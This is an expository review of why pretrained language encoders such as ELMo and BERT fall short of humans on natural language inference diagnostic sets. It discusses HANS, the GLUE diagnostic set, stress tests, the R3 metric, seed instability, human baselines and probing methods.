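# Why Pretrained Language Encoders Fall Short of Humans on Diagnostic Inference Sets

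## The gap and the two explanations offered for it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about the truth of another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) give an easy case in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." The label is entailment, and all four people who checked the pair agreed. If the hypothesis said that the controller heard nothing from the flight, the label would be contradiction.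 If it said that the controller was frightened, the label would be neutral.

Williams and colleagues valued the task for its simple output. A model that has to write a translation can fail for many reasons, but they argued that when a model only has to choose among three labels, the only hard part is extracting what the sentences mean. Much of the dispute described here is about whether they are right, since a model might extract the meaning and still choose the wrong label.

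By the end of 2018, models were nearly as accurate as people on ordinary test pairs from this corpus, known as MNLI. The best version of BERT, a model described below, labelled 86.7% of them correctly, while individual annotators agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time. But models of the same kind did far worse than people on diagnostic sets, which are small tests that experts write to isolate particular points of grammar, logic or knowledge.

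One explanation for this gap is that the pretrained network that turns text into vectors does not supply the features that such reasoning needs. The other is that the network supplies them, but the training data or the final classification step does not exploit them. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, named these the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the Missed Connection Hypothesis, respectively. Fixing the first problem requires a better pretrained network, which is expensive, while a few hundred well-chosen training examples might be enough to fix the second.

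### How ELMo and BERT divide the work

A system for NLI usually has two parts. The first is a pretrained encoder, which turns a text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. Developers train the encoder beforehand on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words. The second part is the target-task classifier, also called the head, which takes the encoder's vectors and outputs a label. The head starts from random weights, so it learns only from the labelled examples. ELMo and BERT, the two encoders at the centre of the early debate, divide the work between these parts in nearly opposite ways.

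Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo from two language models, one that reads left to right and predicts the next word and one that reads right to left and predicts the previous one. Both are LSTMs, networks that process text a word at a time. Together they yield three vectors for each word: one that ignores the context and one from each of two layers. To use ELMo on a new task, a developer freezes all its weights, so that they stay fixed while the classifier trains. The task learns only how to mix the layers:

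ELMo(k) = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the three vectors for word k, the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the result. The three weights and γ are learned, and all the rest of the learning happens in the classifier, which is therefore large. For NLI, Peters and colleagues used an existing system in which an LSTM processes both sentences, an attention layer compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis, a second LSTM composes the comparisons, and a pooling step reduces the result to one vector for the output layer. On SNLI, an older NLI corpus based on image captions, this system scored 88.0% without ELMo and 88.7% with it, so most of the inference was happening in the layers above the encoder.

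*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reverses this. It uses a Transformer, a network in which every layer updates each word's vector by attending to all the other words. Its pretraining tasks were filling in hidden words (15% of the text) and judging whether one passage follows another. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as a single sequence, so the encoder itself compares them. Every input starts with a special classification marker, CLS, whose vector in the last layer serves as the summary of the pair. The classifier is logistic regression on this vector, with one row of weights per label and a softmax that turns the three scores into probabilities. In the smaller version of BERT the vector has 768 entries, so three labels require 2,304 new weights, against some 110 million in the encoder. So few weights can't be expected to do the reasoning, so the developer fine-tunes the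 whole model, using the labelled examples to adjust the encoder's weights along with the classifier's.

Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning, because pretraining shapes it only for judging whether two passages belong together.

Either encoder could in principle be frozen or fine-tuned. Devlin and colleagues also tested a frozen BERT, with a two-layer LSTM on top, on tagging names of people and places, and the best frozen variant came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning. But most work on NLI followed the default recipes, so what a low score can mean depends on which default was used.

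### The study that posed the question

The two explanations appear together in an appendix to *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (Wang, Hula and colleagues, 2018). The study mainly examined whether pretraining an encoder on other tasks, such as translation, predicting replies on Reddit or NLI itself, could match or supplement the standard method of predicting words.

They compared encoders in three settings. In the first, they pretrained an LSTM encoder on one task and froze it. In the second, they kept ELMo frozen, trained another LSTM on top of it on an intermediate task, and then froze that too. In the third, they fine-tuned all of BERT on an intermediate task and then again on the target task. This gave 53 encoders, each of which they tested on the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Four of the nine tasks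 are forms of NLI, and the others include judging grammaticality, sentiment and paraphrase. In total, they trained 477 models.

BERT's classifier was logistic regression on the CLS vector. For the larger sentence-pair tasks, the LSTM and ELMo encoders used a classifier that applied attention between all pairs of words, another LSTM, and pooling. A small neural network then took the two sentence vectors, along with their product and difference, as input.

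The results already gave some reason to look beyond the encoder. An LSTM with random weights and no pretraining averaged 68.2 across the GLUE tasks, compared with 70.4 for the best pretrained LSTM and 78.8 for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues called the strength of the random baselines worrying. The random encoder did receive ELMo's pretrained word vectors as input, but most of its score must still have come from the classifier and the labelled data.

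GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of about 1,000 expert-written NLI pairs. The set has no training data, so Wang and colleagues tested each model's MNLI classifier on it. People score roughly 80 on a scale where uninformed guessing scores about 0, while the highest score for any model in any of the set's four categories was 41.7. In Appendix F, Wang and colleagues concluded that either none of their encoders extracted features suitable for robust reasoning, or the MNLI training set and the target-task classifier could not exploit whatever suitable features the encoders did extract.

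That sentence names the encoder, the training set and the classifier as possible sources of the fault. The study was not designed to separate them. It varied the encoder a great deal, but every diagnostic score came from a classifier trained on MNLI, so a weakness in MNLI would lower all the models' scores and could not be distinguished from a weakness shared by all the encoders. The jump from ELMo to BERT, the largest in the study, doesn't separate the three either, because the encoder, the size of the classifier and the choice between freezing and fine-tuning all changed at once. Wang and colleagues also had little computing time for tuning their models, and wrote that this limited their ability to diagnose poor results.

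One observation in the appendix leans towards the explanation that the classifier does not use some of the encoder's features. ELMo helped more on diagnostic examples that depend on knowledge of the world or of word meanings than on those that depend on sentence structure. Wang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because Zhang and Bowman had reported in 2018 that pretraining on word prediction helps with tasks about sentence structure. If the encoder carried structural information in that earlier experiment, the classifier may be failing to use it here. In the GLUE baselines, adding attention to the classifier changed diagnostic scores more than adding ELMo did, which also points to the classifier.

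The way people wrote the training set is an independent reason to suspect it. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Williams and colleagues took premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. They showed each premise to a crowdworker, who wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The easiest way to write a definitely correct sentence is to reuse the words of the premise. Min and colleagues suspect that many workers did this, and report that in the MNLI training set the rule "same words, therefore entailment" is often right and almost never wrong. Training therefore rarely penalizes a model for learning the rule. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced the diagnostic set HANS to detect models that rely on this shortcut.

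This worry still applies to larger models. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues found in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that fine-tuning large language models on NLI data improved their performance on familiar test pairs but greatly reduced it on unfamiliar ones.

### What "the encoder lacks it" can mean

When the encoder is frozen, the two explanations concern separate parts of the model. ELMo's weights do not change during MNLI training, so if a feature is missing from its vectors, pretraining did not put it there, and if the feature is present but the answers are still wrong, the problem is in the layers above the encoder.

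Fine-tuning on MNLI blurs this distinction because it changes the encoder. If a fine-tuned BERT fails on a type of sentence, the relevant feature may have been absent after pretraining, or it may have been lost in fine-tuning as the weights adapted to a training set where it never helped. It may also have survived into the final CLS vector but had no effect on the output of the classifier's 2,304 weights. In the first two cases, it is natural to say that the encoder lacks the feature, but the causes and remedies differ.

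Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, tested whether fine-tuning on MNLI erases linguistic information from BERT. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to recover linguistic properties before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy at labelling semantic roles, roughly the part each phrase plays in an event, fell by 0.36 points from 92.87. The largest drop among the eight properties was 2.18 points, for phrase labels. A BERT with random weights did 15.04 points worse on semantic roles than the pretrained one. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its linguistic features, even if the features play no part in its predictions. The effect of fine-tuning may be less uniform than this suggests. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing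 for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) tested information about whole sentences and found that the effect depended on the encoder, the training task and the property, with larger changes in the higher layers.

The clearest evidence for the third case, in which a feature reaches the CLS vector but goes unused, comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and found that it correctly classified only 32.4% of the HANS pairs where shared words mislead. They then kept the encoder fixed and used HANS labels to fit a new linear boundary to its CLS vectors. This boundary separated entailment from non-entailment with 95.6% accuracy, against 56.2% when they shuffled the labels. HANS sentences come from templates, so some of this separability might reflect the templates rather than inference. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the CLS vector contains nothing useful.

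A feature may also exist in the vectors of individual words, or in the middle layers, but never reach the CLS vector. That vector means little before fine-tuning, so MNLI training has to gather information into it, and a training set full of shortcuts doesn't reward gathering sentence structure. The classifier then lacks the feature even though the encoder has it. The probing results of Merchant and colleagues, which concern words and phrases, are compatible with this.

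Here, "encoder" means the pretrained encoder before any NLI training, which helps keep the explanations apart. A feature that fine-tuning destroys, or never gathers into the CLS vector, therefore counts as unused, because pretraining supplied it and MNLI training failed to use it.

### Present, accessible, used

The word "has" requires the same care. Min and colleagues give the example of "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer," which contain the same words, though neither entails the other. To recognize this, a model needs to represent who did what to whom.

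Such a feature is present if it can be recovered from the encoder's internal vectors by any means. This is a weak requirement because the words and their order already determine who saw whom, so a sufficiently powerful network could work out the answer itself from almost any vectors that preserve them.

A feature is accessible if a simple classifier, such as a linear one, can recover it from a few examples. Accessibility is closer to what matters for an NLI system, because the system's head is often a classifier of this kind.

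A model uses the feature if its answers depend on it. A model that uses the roles of lawyer and actor will predict that "The lawyer saw the actor" entails "The actor was seen by the lawyer", but will no longer predict entailment if the two nouns are swapped in one of the sentences. A model that counts shared words will predict entailment in both cases.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon without fine-tuning. For each of 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", they compared the model's vector with its vectors for the passive version, which describes the same event, and for a version with the two people swapped, which describes the opposite event. People judge the similarity of such sentences by the events they describe, but the models' sentence vectors mainly reflected grammatical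 form. The researchers found little evidence of the roles (who did what to whom) in any subset of the vectors' units. Yet some attention heads, the components that determine which words a given word draws on, tracked the roles reliably whatever the grammatical form. The feature was therefore present in these models, but hardly accessible from the vector that a classifier would normally receive.

Models fine-tuned from the same encoder also differ in how they use it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, compared many copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. The copies had similar accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. The pretrained encoder alone cannot explain this spread, so a single fine-tuned model is poor evidence of the information the encoder provides.

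### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of test bear on the question, and the explanations make different predictions for each.

| Test | If the feature is missing | If the feature is unused |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the pretrained encoder for the feature | The probe does little better than it would on an untrained network | A simple probe recovers the feature from few examples |
| Refit the classifier while the encoder stays fixed | Scores on new diagnostic examples stay low | Scores rise sharply |
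| Add a few informative examples to MNLI | Little gain, and only on the construction added; real progress takes many examples | Large gain, which spreads to constructions that the new examples do not contain |
| Swap in another encoder, with the same data and classifier | Scores rise if the new encoder has the feature | Scores stay about where they were |

Min and colleagues, who made the predictions for added examples, point out that both explanations can be true at once, each for different features. An encoder might represent subjects and objects well but passives badly, so the explanations have to be tested for one construction at a time rather than for the encoder as a whole.

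Fine-tuning makes two of the rows harder to interpret. Refitting the classifier on the fine-tuned encoder will fail if the feature never existed, but also if MNLI training erased it or left it outside the CLS vector. Only the same test on the pretrained encoder, with a classifier that can use all the word vectors, can distinguish these cases. A higher score after swapping encoders is also ambiguous. The new encoder may have a feature the old one lacked, or it may hold the same feature in a form that MNLI training picks up more easily.

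## Measuring models and people on diagnostic sets

All four tests end in a score on a diagnostic set, so the evidence for either explanation is only as good as those scores. The early debate relied mostly on three sets: HANS, the diagnostic set that comes with GLUE, and a group of automatically generated "stress tests". A score on any of them can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

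### Building the GLUE diagnostic set

To build GLUE's diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues began with a list of linguistic phenomena based roughly on FraCaS, an older suite for testing linguistic theories. For each phenomenon, they looked for a real sentence in news stories, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers that could easily illustrate it. They edited the sentence to produce a pair, changing as few words as possible. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, so about 550 pairs gave 1,100 examples. Where they could, they made several pairs with different labels from the same source sentence.

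One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". With the first sentence as premise, the label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight. With the second as premise, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying. In another pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in one sentence and "has not been considered" in the other. The first sentence doesn't entail the second, because people may have considered a time without setting one. The second entails the first, because if nobody has considered a time, nobody has set one.

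In both pairs the wording barely changes, but the label depends on the direction of inference. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will be right in one direction and wrong in the other.

Each example has one or more tags, which fall into four categories: word meaning (368 examples), sentence structure (424), logic (364) and knowledge of the world (284). The counts add up to more than 1,100 because some examples fall under several categories, such as the hummingbird pair, which counts under both word meaning and logic. The mix of labels also varies by category, with contradictions making up 13.7% of the sentence-structure examples and 31.7% of the knowledge examples. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues advise comparing different models on the same category rather than comparing one model's scores across categories.

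Wang and colleagues also checked the set for a flaw that other researchers had found in crowdsourced NLI data. In SNLI and MNLI, a classifier that never sees the premise can do far better than chance, because some words in the hypothesis hint at the label. "Not", for example, is common in contradictions. Wang's team trained two simple classifiers on hypotheses alone, one from SNLI and one from MNLI. They scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, about chance for three labels, so the hypothesis cues in those corpora are useless there. The check doesn't cover cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, although labelling each pair in both directions makes overlap less useful.

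### R3 and a worked example

Of the 1,100 labels, 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. A model that always answers entailment would score 42% accuracy without reading anything. Wang and colleagues therefore used R3, a correlation between predicted and correct labels that Jan Gorodkin published in 2004. It extends a standard two-class statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient, to three classes:

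R3 = (c·s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²)]

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number the model gets right. For each label k, tₖ is the number of examples that truly have the label and pₖ is the number to which the model assigns it. The sum Σ pₖtₖ, divided by s, is the expected number of correct answers from a model that assigns labels at random in the same proportions. The numerator measures how far the model exceeds this chance level, and the denominator scales the result so that a perfect model scores 1.

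For 100 examples with the set's split of 42, 35 and 23, the squared true counts sum to 1,764 + 1,225 + 529 = 3,518, so the second factor under the root is always 10,000 − 3,518 = 6,482.

- A model that always answers entailment gets 42 right. The numerator is 42 × 100 − 100 × 42 = 0. The denominator is also 0, because the model never varies its answer, and by convention R3 is then 0.
- Suppose a model gets 60 right and predicts entailment 60 times, neutral 25 times and contradiction 15 times. The expected-luck sum is 60 × 42 + 25 × 35 + 15 × 23 = 3,740, so the numerator is 6,000 − 3,740 = 2,260. The first factor under the root is 10,000 − 4,450 = 5,550, and the root of 5,550 × 6,482 is about 5,998. R3 is about 0.38.
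- Suppose a model gets 87 right and uses the labels in exactly the true proportions. The numerator is 8,700 − 3,518 = 5,182, the denominator is 6,482, and R3 is about 0.80.

When a model predicts each label as often as it occurs, R3 is the fraction of the distance from chance accuracy to perfect accuracy that the model has covered. Chance accuracy here is 35%, so an R3 of 0.28 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100, as are those below.

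### How far models fell short

The human score of 80 is the average R3 of six NLP researchers, who labelled 50 randomly chosen pairs (100 examples). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The best of the GLUE baselines, which used ELMo with an attention layer between the two sentences and was trained on MNLI alone, scored 28. It scored 85 on examples with universal quantifiers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fact that spotting a word like "all" is often enough. It scored −3 on "downward monotone" examples, such as the meeting pair, where a negation reverses the usual direction of inference. On these examples, the attention models noticed that one sentence replaced a word with a more general one or left a word out, but they drew the inference in the wrong direction. They had detected a relevant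 difference between the sentences and misused it, which counts against the idea that low scores simply mean missing features.

The later study of 53 encoders by Wang and colleagues, with partly the same authors, broke the diagnostic scores down by category.

| Encoder | Knowledge | Word meaning | Logic | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with random weights | 17.6 | 19.6 | 12.5 | 26.9 |
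| ELMo, with a random LSTM on top | 19.2 | 22.9 | 9.8 | 25.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI only | 20.3 | 36.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 |
| Highest score of any encoder | 21.3 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 41.7 |

BERT improved on the random encoder by about 17 points on word meaning and 14 on sentence structure, but by less than 3 on knowledge. ELMo made little difference in any category. The two LSTMs that Wang and colleagues pretrained to predict words scored below the random encoder in all four categories, although one of them tied for the best average on the main GLUE tasks. An encoder can therefore do better on a benchmark without doing better on the diagnostic set.

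The human figure of roughly 80 applies to the whole set. Nobody measured people's scores by category, and the sample of 100 examples, only about 26 of them knowledge examples, would have been too small for that. The table therefore can't show where models fall furthest behind people. Knowledge may look like the models' weakest category partly because people also find those examples harder or more debatable.

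The published scores probably contain a mistake. The encoders pretrained on English–German and English–Russian translation have identical scores in all four categories, down to the decimal, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. The mistake would affect only those two rows, and neither encoder scores near the top.

More worryingly, scores with the same encoder differ by about 10 points between the two studies, which is not much less than the gain from ELMo to BERT. Both studies put an attention classifier on top of ELMo and trained it on MNLI. In the GLUE paper, this scored 23 on logic and 35 on sentence structure. In the later study, which added an LSTM, it scored 14.4 and 23.9. The gap may be due to differences in the layers above ELMo and in training settings, or to the GLUE paper reporting the best of three runs.

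### HANS

The GLUE set covers many phenomena thinly. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced, tests only the shared-words shortcut, in three versions.

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor."
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced."
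- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. In the MNLI training set, the lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle these by learning that a dropped "not" means contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule.

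For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun can sensibly be the subject of any verb or the object of any transitive verb, which means a model can't reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as implausible. Where an example depends on the grammar of a particular verb, that verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

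Each of the 30 subcases in HANS has a single fixed label. In one passive subcase, the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" is paired with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", and the label is always entailment. In another, the hypothesis keeps the nouns in their original order ("The authors supported the tourists"), and the label is always non-entailment. The fixed labels do no harm when a model trains only on MNLI, but a model that trains on HANS-like sentences can get the label by recognizing the template, without understanding who supported whom.

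HANS also merges contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment, because the difference was often unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But a person who says it normally implies that the actor did not help the judge, which suggests contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three models that were not pretrained on word prediction: one that ignores word order, one that uses an LSTM and one that follows the parse tree. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. Its results on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were as follows.

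| Rule | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The breakdown shows that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, even though the average of these six numbers, about 55%, looks like random guessing. The other three models did the same, in most cases even more consistently.

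BERT's accuracy also varied by sentence type. On examples where the rules give the wrong answer, it got 39% right for conjunctions such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists." It got about half right for clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", and 0% for swapped subjects and objects and for misleading passives.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected the training data more than BERT's representations. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling the subject from other nouns in the sentence. The three researchers thought a short round of fine-tuning was unlikely to have removed this ability, so BERT probably had the information about subjects and objects but had never learned from MNLI that it matters for inference. This argument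 is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because finding a subject to choose between "is" and "are" is a simpler task than comparing the roles in two sentences.

### Stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors made by the best sentence encoder on MNLI at the time and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, and 26% had no visible cause. They then wrote programs to generate many examples of the common types.

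Their "competence tests" require reasoning. The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite, so "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story" and the pair is labeled a contradiction. The number test takes sentences from algebra problems and changes the quantities, or adds "more than" or "less than". The "distraction tests" add irrelevant text without changing the reasoning required. The word overlap test appends "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set, and the negation test appends "and false is not true". Neither phrase can change the right answer. A "noise test" introduces spelling mistakes.

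Naik and colleagues ran these tests on six models, all from before BERT. The model whose errors they had analyzed scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI examples, 15.1% on antonyms, 21.2% on numbers and 47.2% on examples with "and true is true" appended. The best antonym score of any model was 36.4%, barely above guessing.

In HANS, the sentences share all their words, and the models wrongly answer entailment. The distraction tests instead reduce the overlap by appending a phrase, and models then more often wrongly answer neutral. For one model, neutral answers made up 33% of errors on normal examples and 85% on the altered ones. Both results are what one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap.

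The two kinds of stress test deserve different weight as evidence about whether models lack features or fail to use them. A model that fails on antonyms may not represent the fact that "love" and "hate" are opposites. A model that fails when someone adds "and true is true" had classified the same pair correctly without the phrase, so it already had what it needed for the original inference. Naik and colleagues also retrained a simple LSTM model on examples containing their negation phrase. Its accuracy reached 68.9% with that phrase but only 49.0% with "green is not red", so the model had learned to ignore one particular phrase.

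### Scores that depend on the random seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. These differences had little effect on performance on MNLI itself, where every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average.

On HANS, five of the six main categories were also fairly stable. In the sixth, where the lexical overlap rule fails, copies scored between 5% and 55%, and in one of its subcategories between 4% and 76%. The original HANS paper reported 16% for the whole category, but a different seed could easily have given 40%. The conclusion that BERT does badly would still hold, because even the best copies scored only slightly above guessing. But if two encoders were compared using one training run each, luck could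 decide which scored higher.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same problem across more models and test sets, using ten seeds for each. The gap between the best and worst run was 10 points on the number stress test and 4 points on HANS. The HANS gap is smaller than the swings among the 100 copies because it is an average over all categories. A 50-point change in one of six categories, with the others unchanged, moves the average by only about 8 points.

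Zhou and colleagues traced the instability mainly to the test sets themselves. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy over N examples then splits into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · [Σ Var(xᵢ) + Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

The first sum covers the randomness of each example on its own, and the second covers how much each pair of examples tends to be right or wrong together. The second sum is small in a varied set like MNLI. Zhou and colleagues found strong correlations between examples in HANS, and they found that the second sum was much larger than the first across the unstable sets.

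For estimating a model's ability, a subcase of 1,000 sentences from one template is worth far fewer than 1,000 independent examples. Suppose each example has a 50% chance of being right over many training runs. If the examples are independent, accuracy on the subcase will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across runs. If the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong in each run, the standard deviation is 50 points. Sentences from one template are closer to the second case, since a model that handles "The doctor saw the lawyer" properly will probably handle "The judge saw the actor" too.

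The instability also undermines the usual practice of keeping the model version that does best on a standard validation set. Zhou and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout training and found correlations above 0.95 between standard sets such as MNLI and SNLI, but low correlations between those and the diagnostic sets. On the number test, accuracy could change dramatically between two consecutive checkpoints of a single run. The best checkpoint for MNLI is therefore a more or less random choice for the diagnostic set.

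The runs seem to reach more than one solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies of BERT that did well where the overlap rule fails lie in a separate basin of the loss landscape from the copies that did badly, although both groups fit MNLI about equally well. Experiments that refit the classifier are needed to tell whether the difference lies in the encoder or the classifier on top.

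The GLUE diagnostic set should suffer less from correlated examples, because people wrote it from varied sentences, but it is small. With 364 logic examples and about half of them right, the sampling error is roughly 4 points of R3 even if the examples are independent, and they aren't quite, since they come in pairs. In the 53-encoder study, Wang and colleagues could not repeat every run, but they repeated three experiments five times. The standard deviation of the average GLUE score was between 0.2 and 0.5, and they gave no such figure for the diagnostic set. Differences of 2 or 3 points between encoders in the table above are too small to rely on. BERT's lead of 14 to 17 points on word meaning and sentence structure is too large to dismiss as noise.

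### Which people, and whose labels

Human scores also depend on how researchers collect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested HANS on crowdworkers and on three linguists who did not know the project. The linguists averaged 97% and the crowdworkers 76%. The crowdworkers' average excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one of ten easy control questions, some of which repeated the premise as the hypothesis. Inattention may still explain part of the 21-point difference, but some of the sentences are also known to mislead readers. Psycholinguists have shown that many people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" believe afterwards that Jerry played the violin.

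On HANS, the crowdworkers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, while BERT scored about 97% and 12%. This pattern matters more than the total scores because it shows that the mistakes people make are not the ones the overlap rule would produce.

MNLI also has more than one human score. The corpus's own annotators scored 88.7%. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on all of GLUE, using crowdworkers who got short instructions and 20 examples for each task. These workers scored 92% on MNLI. BERT scored 86.7%, 2 points below the annotators and about 5 below the crowdworkers. Across GLUE's nine tasks, the crowdworkers averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model in May 2019. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative because the workers had so little training.

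How researchers combine people's answers can matter as much as whom they ask. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor to GLUE, took a majority vote among five crowdworkers for each example. Voting removes individual slips. If each worker is right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The human score of 80 on the GLUE diagnostic set is an average of six individuals, so a vote among the same six would probably have scored higher. But the six were NLP researchers, and crowdworkers would probably have scored lower. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are too unreliable to support claims that models surpass people. One of its examples is that SuperGLUE's human scores come partly from its own crowdsourcing, on 100 examples per task, and partly from the papers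 that introduced the individual tasks.

Some of the human errors are really disagreements among competent readers about what a sentence implies. On the GLUE diagnostic set, a kappa of 0.73 means that two of the researchers gave the same label to roughly 82% of the examples, assuming they used the labels in the set's proportions. An R3 of 80 means that the average researcher disagreed with the reference label on about 13% of examples. Generating examples automatically also produces labels that are doubtful for other reasons. When Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 of their antonym pairs, at least two of them judged only 86 to be contradictions.

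MNLI has the same problem. McCoy, Min and Linzen found that all 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. Some of these require counting or knowing how long a forearm is. Others have questionable labels. In one, the premise gives the share of a hospital chain's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes the figure to a report the premise never mentions. The label is entailment, but neutral is arguably correct.

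Disputed labels can't account for the whole gap, however. The best GLUE baseline has an R3 of 28, which corresponds to about 47 wrong answers in 100. Even if the reference label were unfair in all 13 cases where the average researcher disagreed with it, and the model got every one of them wrong, 34 errors would still need another explanation.

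## Testing whether the encoder holds a feature and uses it

A score on HANS or the GLUE diagnostic set depends on both the encoder and the classifier. To examine the encoder alone, researchers replace the NLI classifier with a probe trained on the encoder's vectors. If a small probe can tell from BERT's vectors which noun is the subject and which is the object, it is hard to blame pretraining when BERT fails on sentences with the two swapped. But how much a successful probe proves has turned out to be a difficult question, and much of the probing research since 2019 is about it.

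### The probing procedure

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used a single procedure, edge probing, to look for eight kinds of linguistic information, including semantic roles, in ELMo, BERT and two other encoders.

1. Choose a property for which labelled data exist. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the person she pushes. Annotators have marked such roles throughout the OntoNotes corpus.
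2. Freeze the encoder, run each sentence through it and keep the vector for each word. For BERT, a learned weighted average of all the layers, as in ELMo, worked better than the top layer.
3. Give the probe only the vectors of the verb and of the phrase whose role it has to label.
4. Train the probe. An attention step reduces each phrase to one vector, and a network with two layers then predicts the role.
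5. Score the probe on new sentences, using F1, which combines precision and recall, and compare the result with the same probe trained on weaker vectors.

The restriction in step 3 makes the test informative. The words "pushed" and "Mary" alone don't show who pushed whom, because "John pushed Mary" contains them too. The probe can succeed only if the vectors for these words reflect their place in the sentence.

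The main baseline is lexical. It gives the probe the vectors from the encoder's bottom layer, which ignore context, and so measures how far the words alone go. Some of the F1 scores:

| Property | ELMo, words only | ELMo | BERT-large, words only | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
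| Core roles (who did it, and to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other roles (such as purpose or cause) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Finer properties of participants | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |

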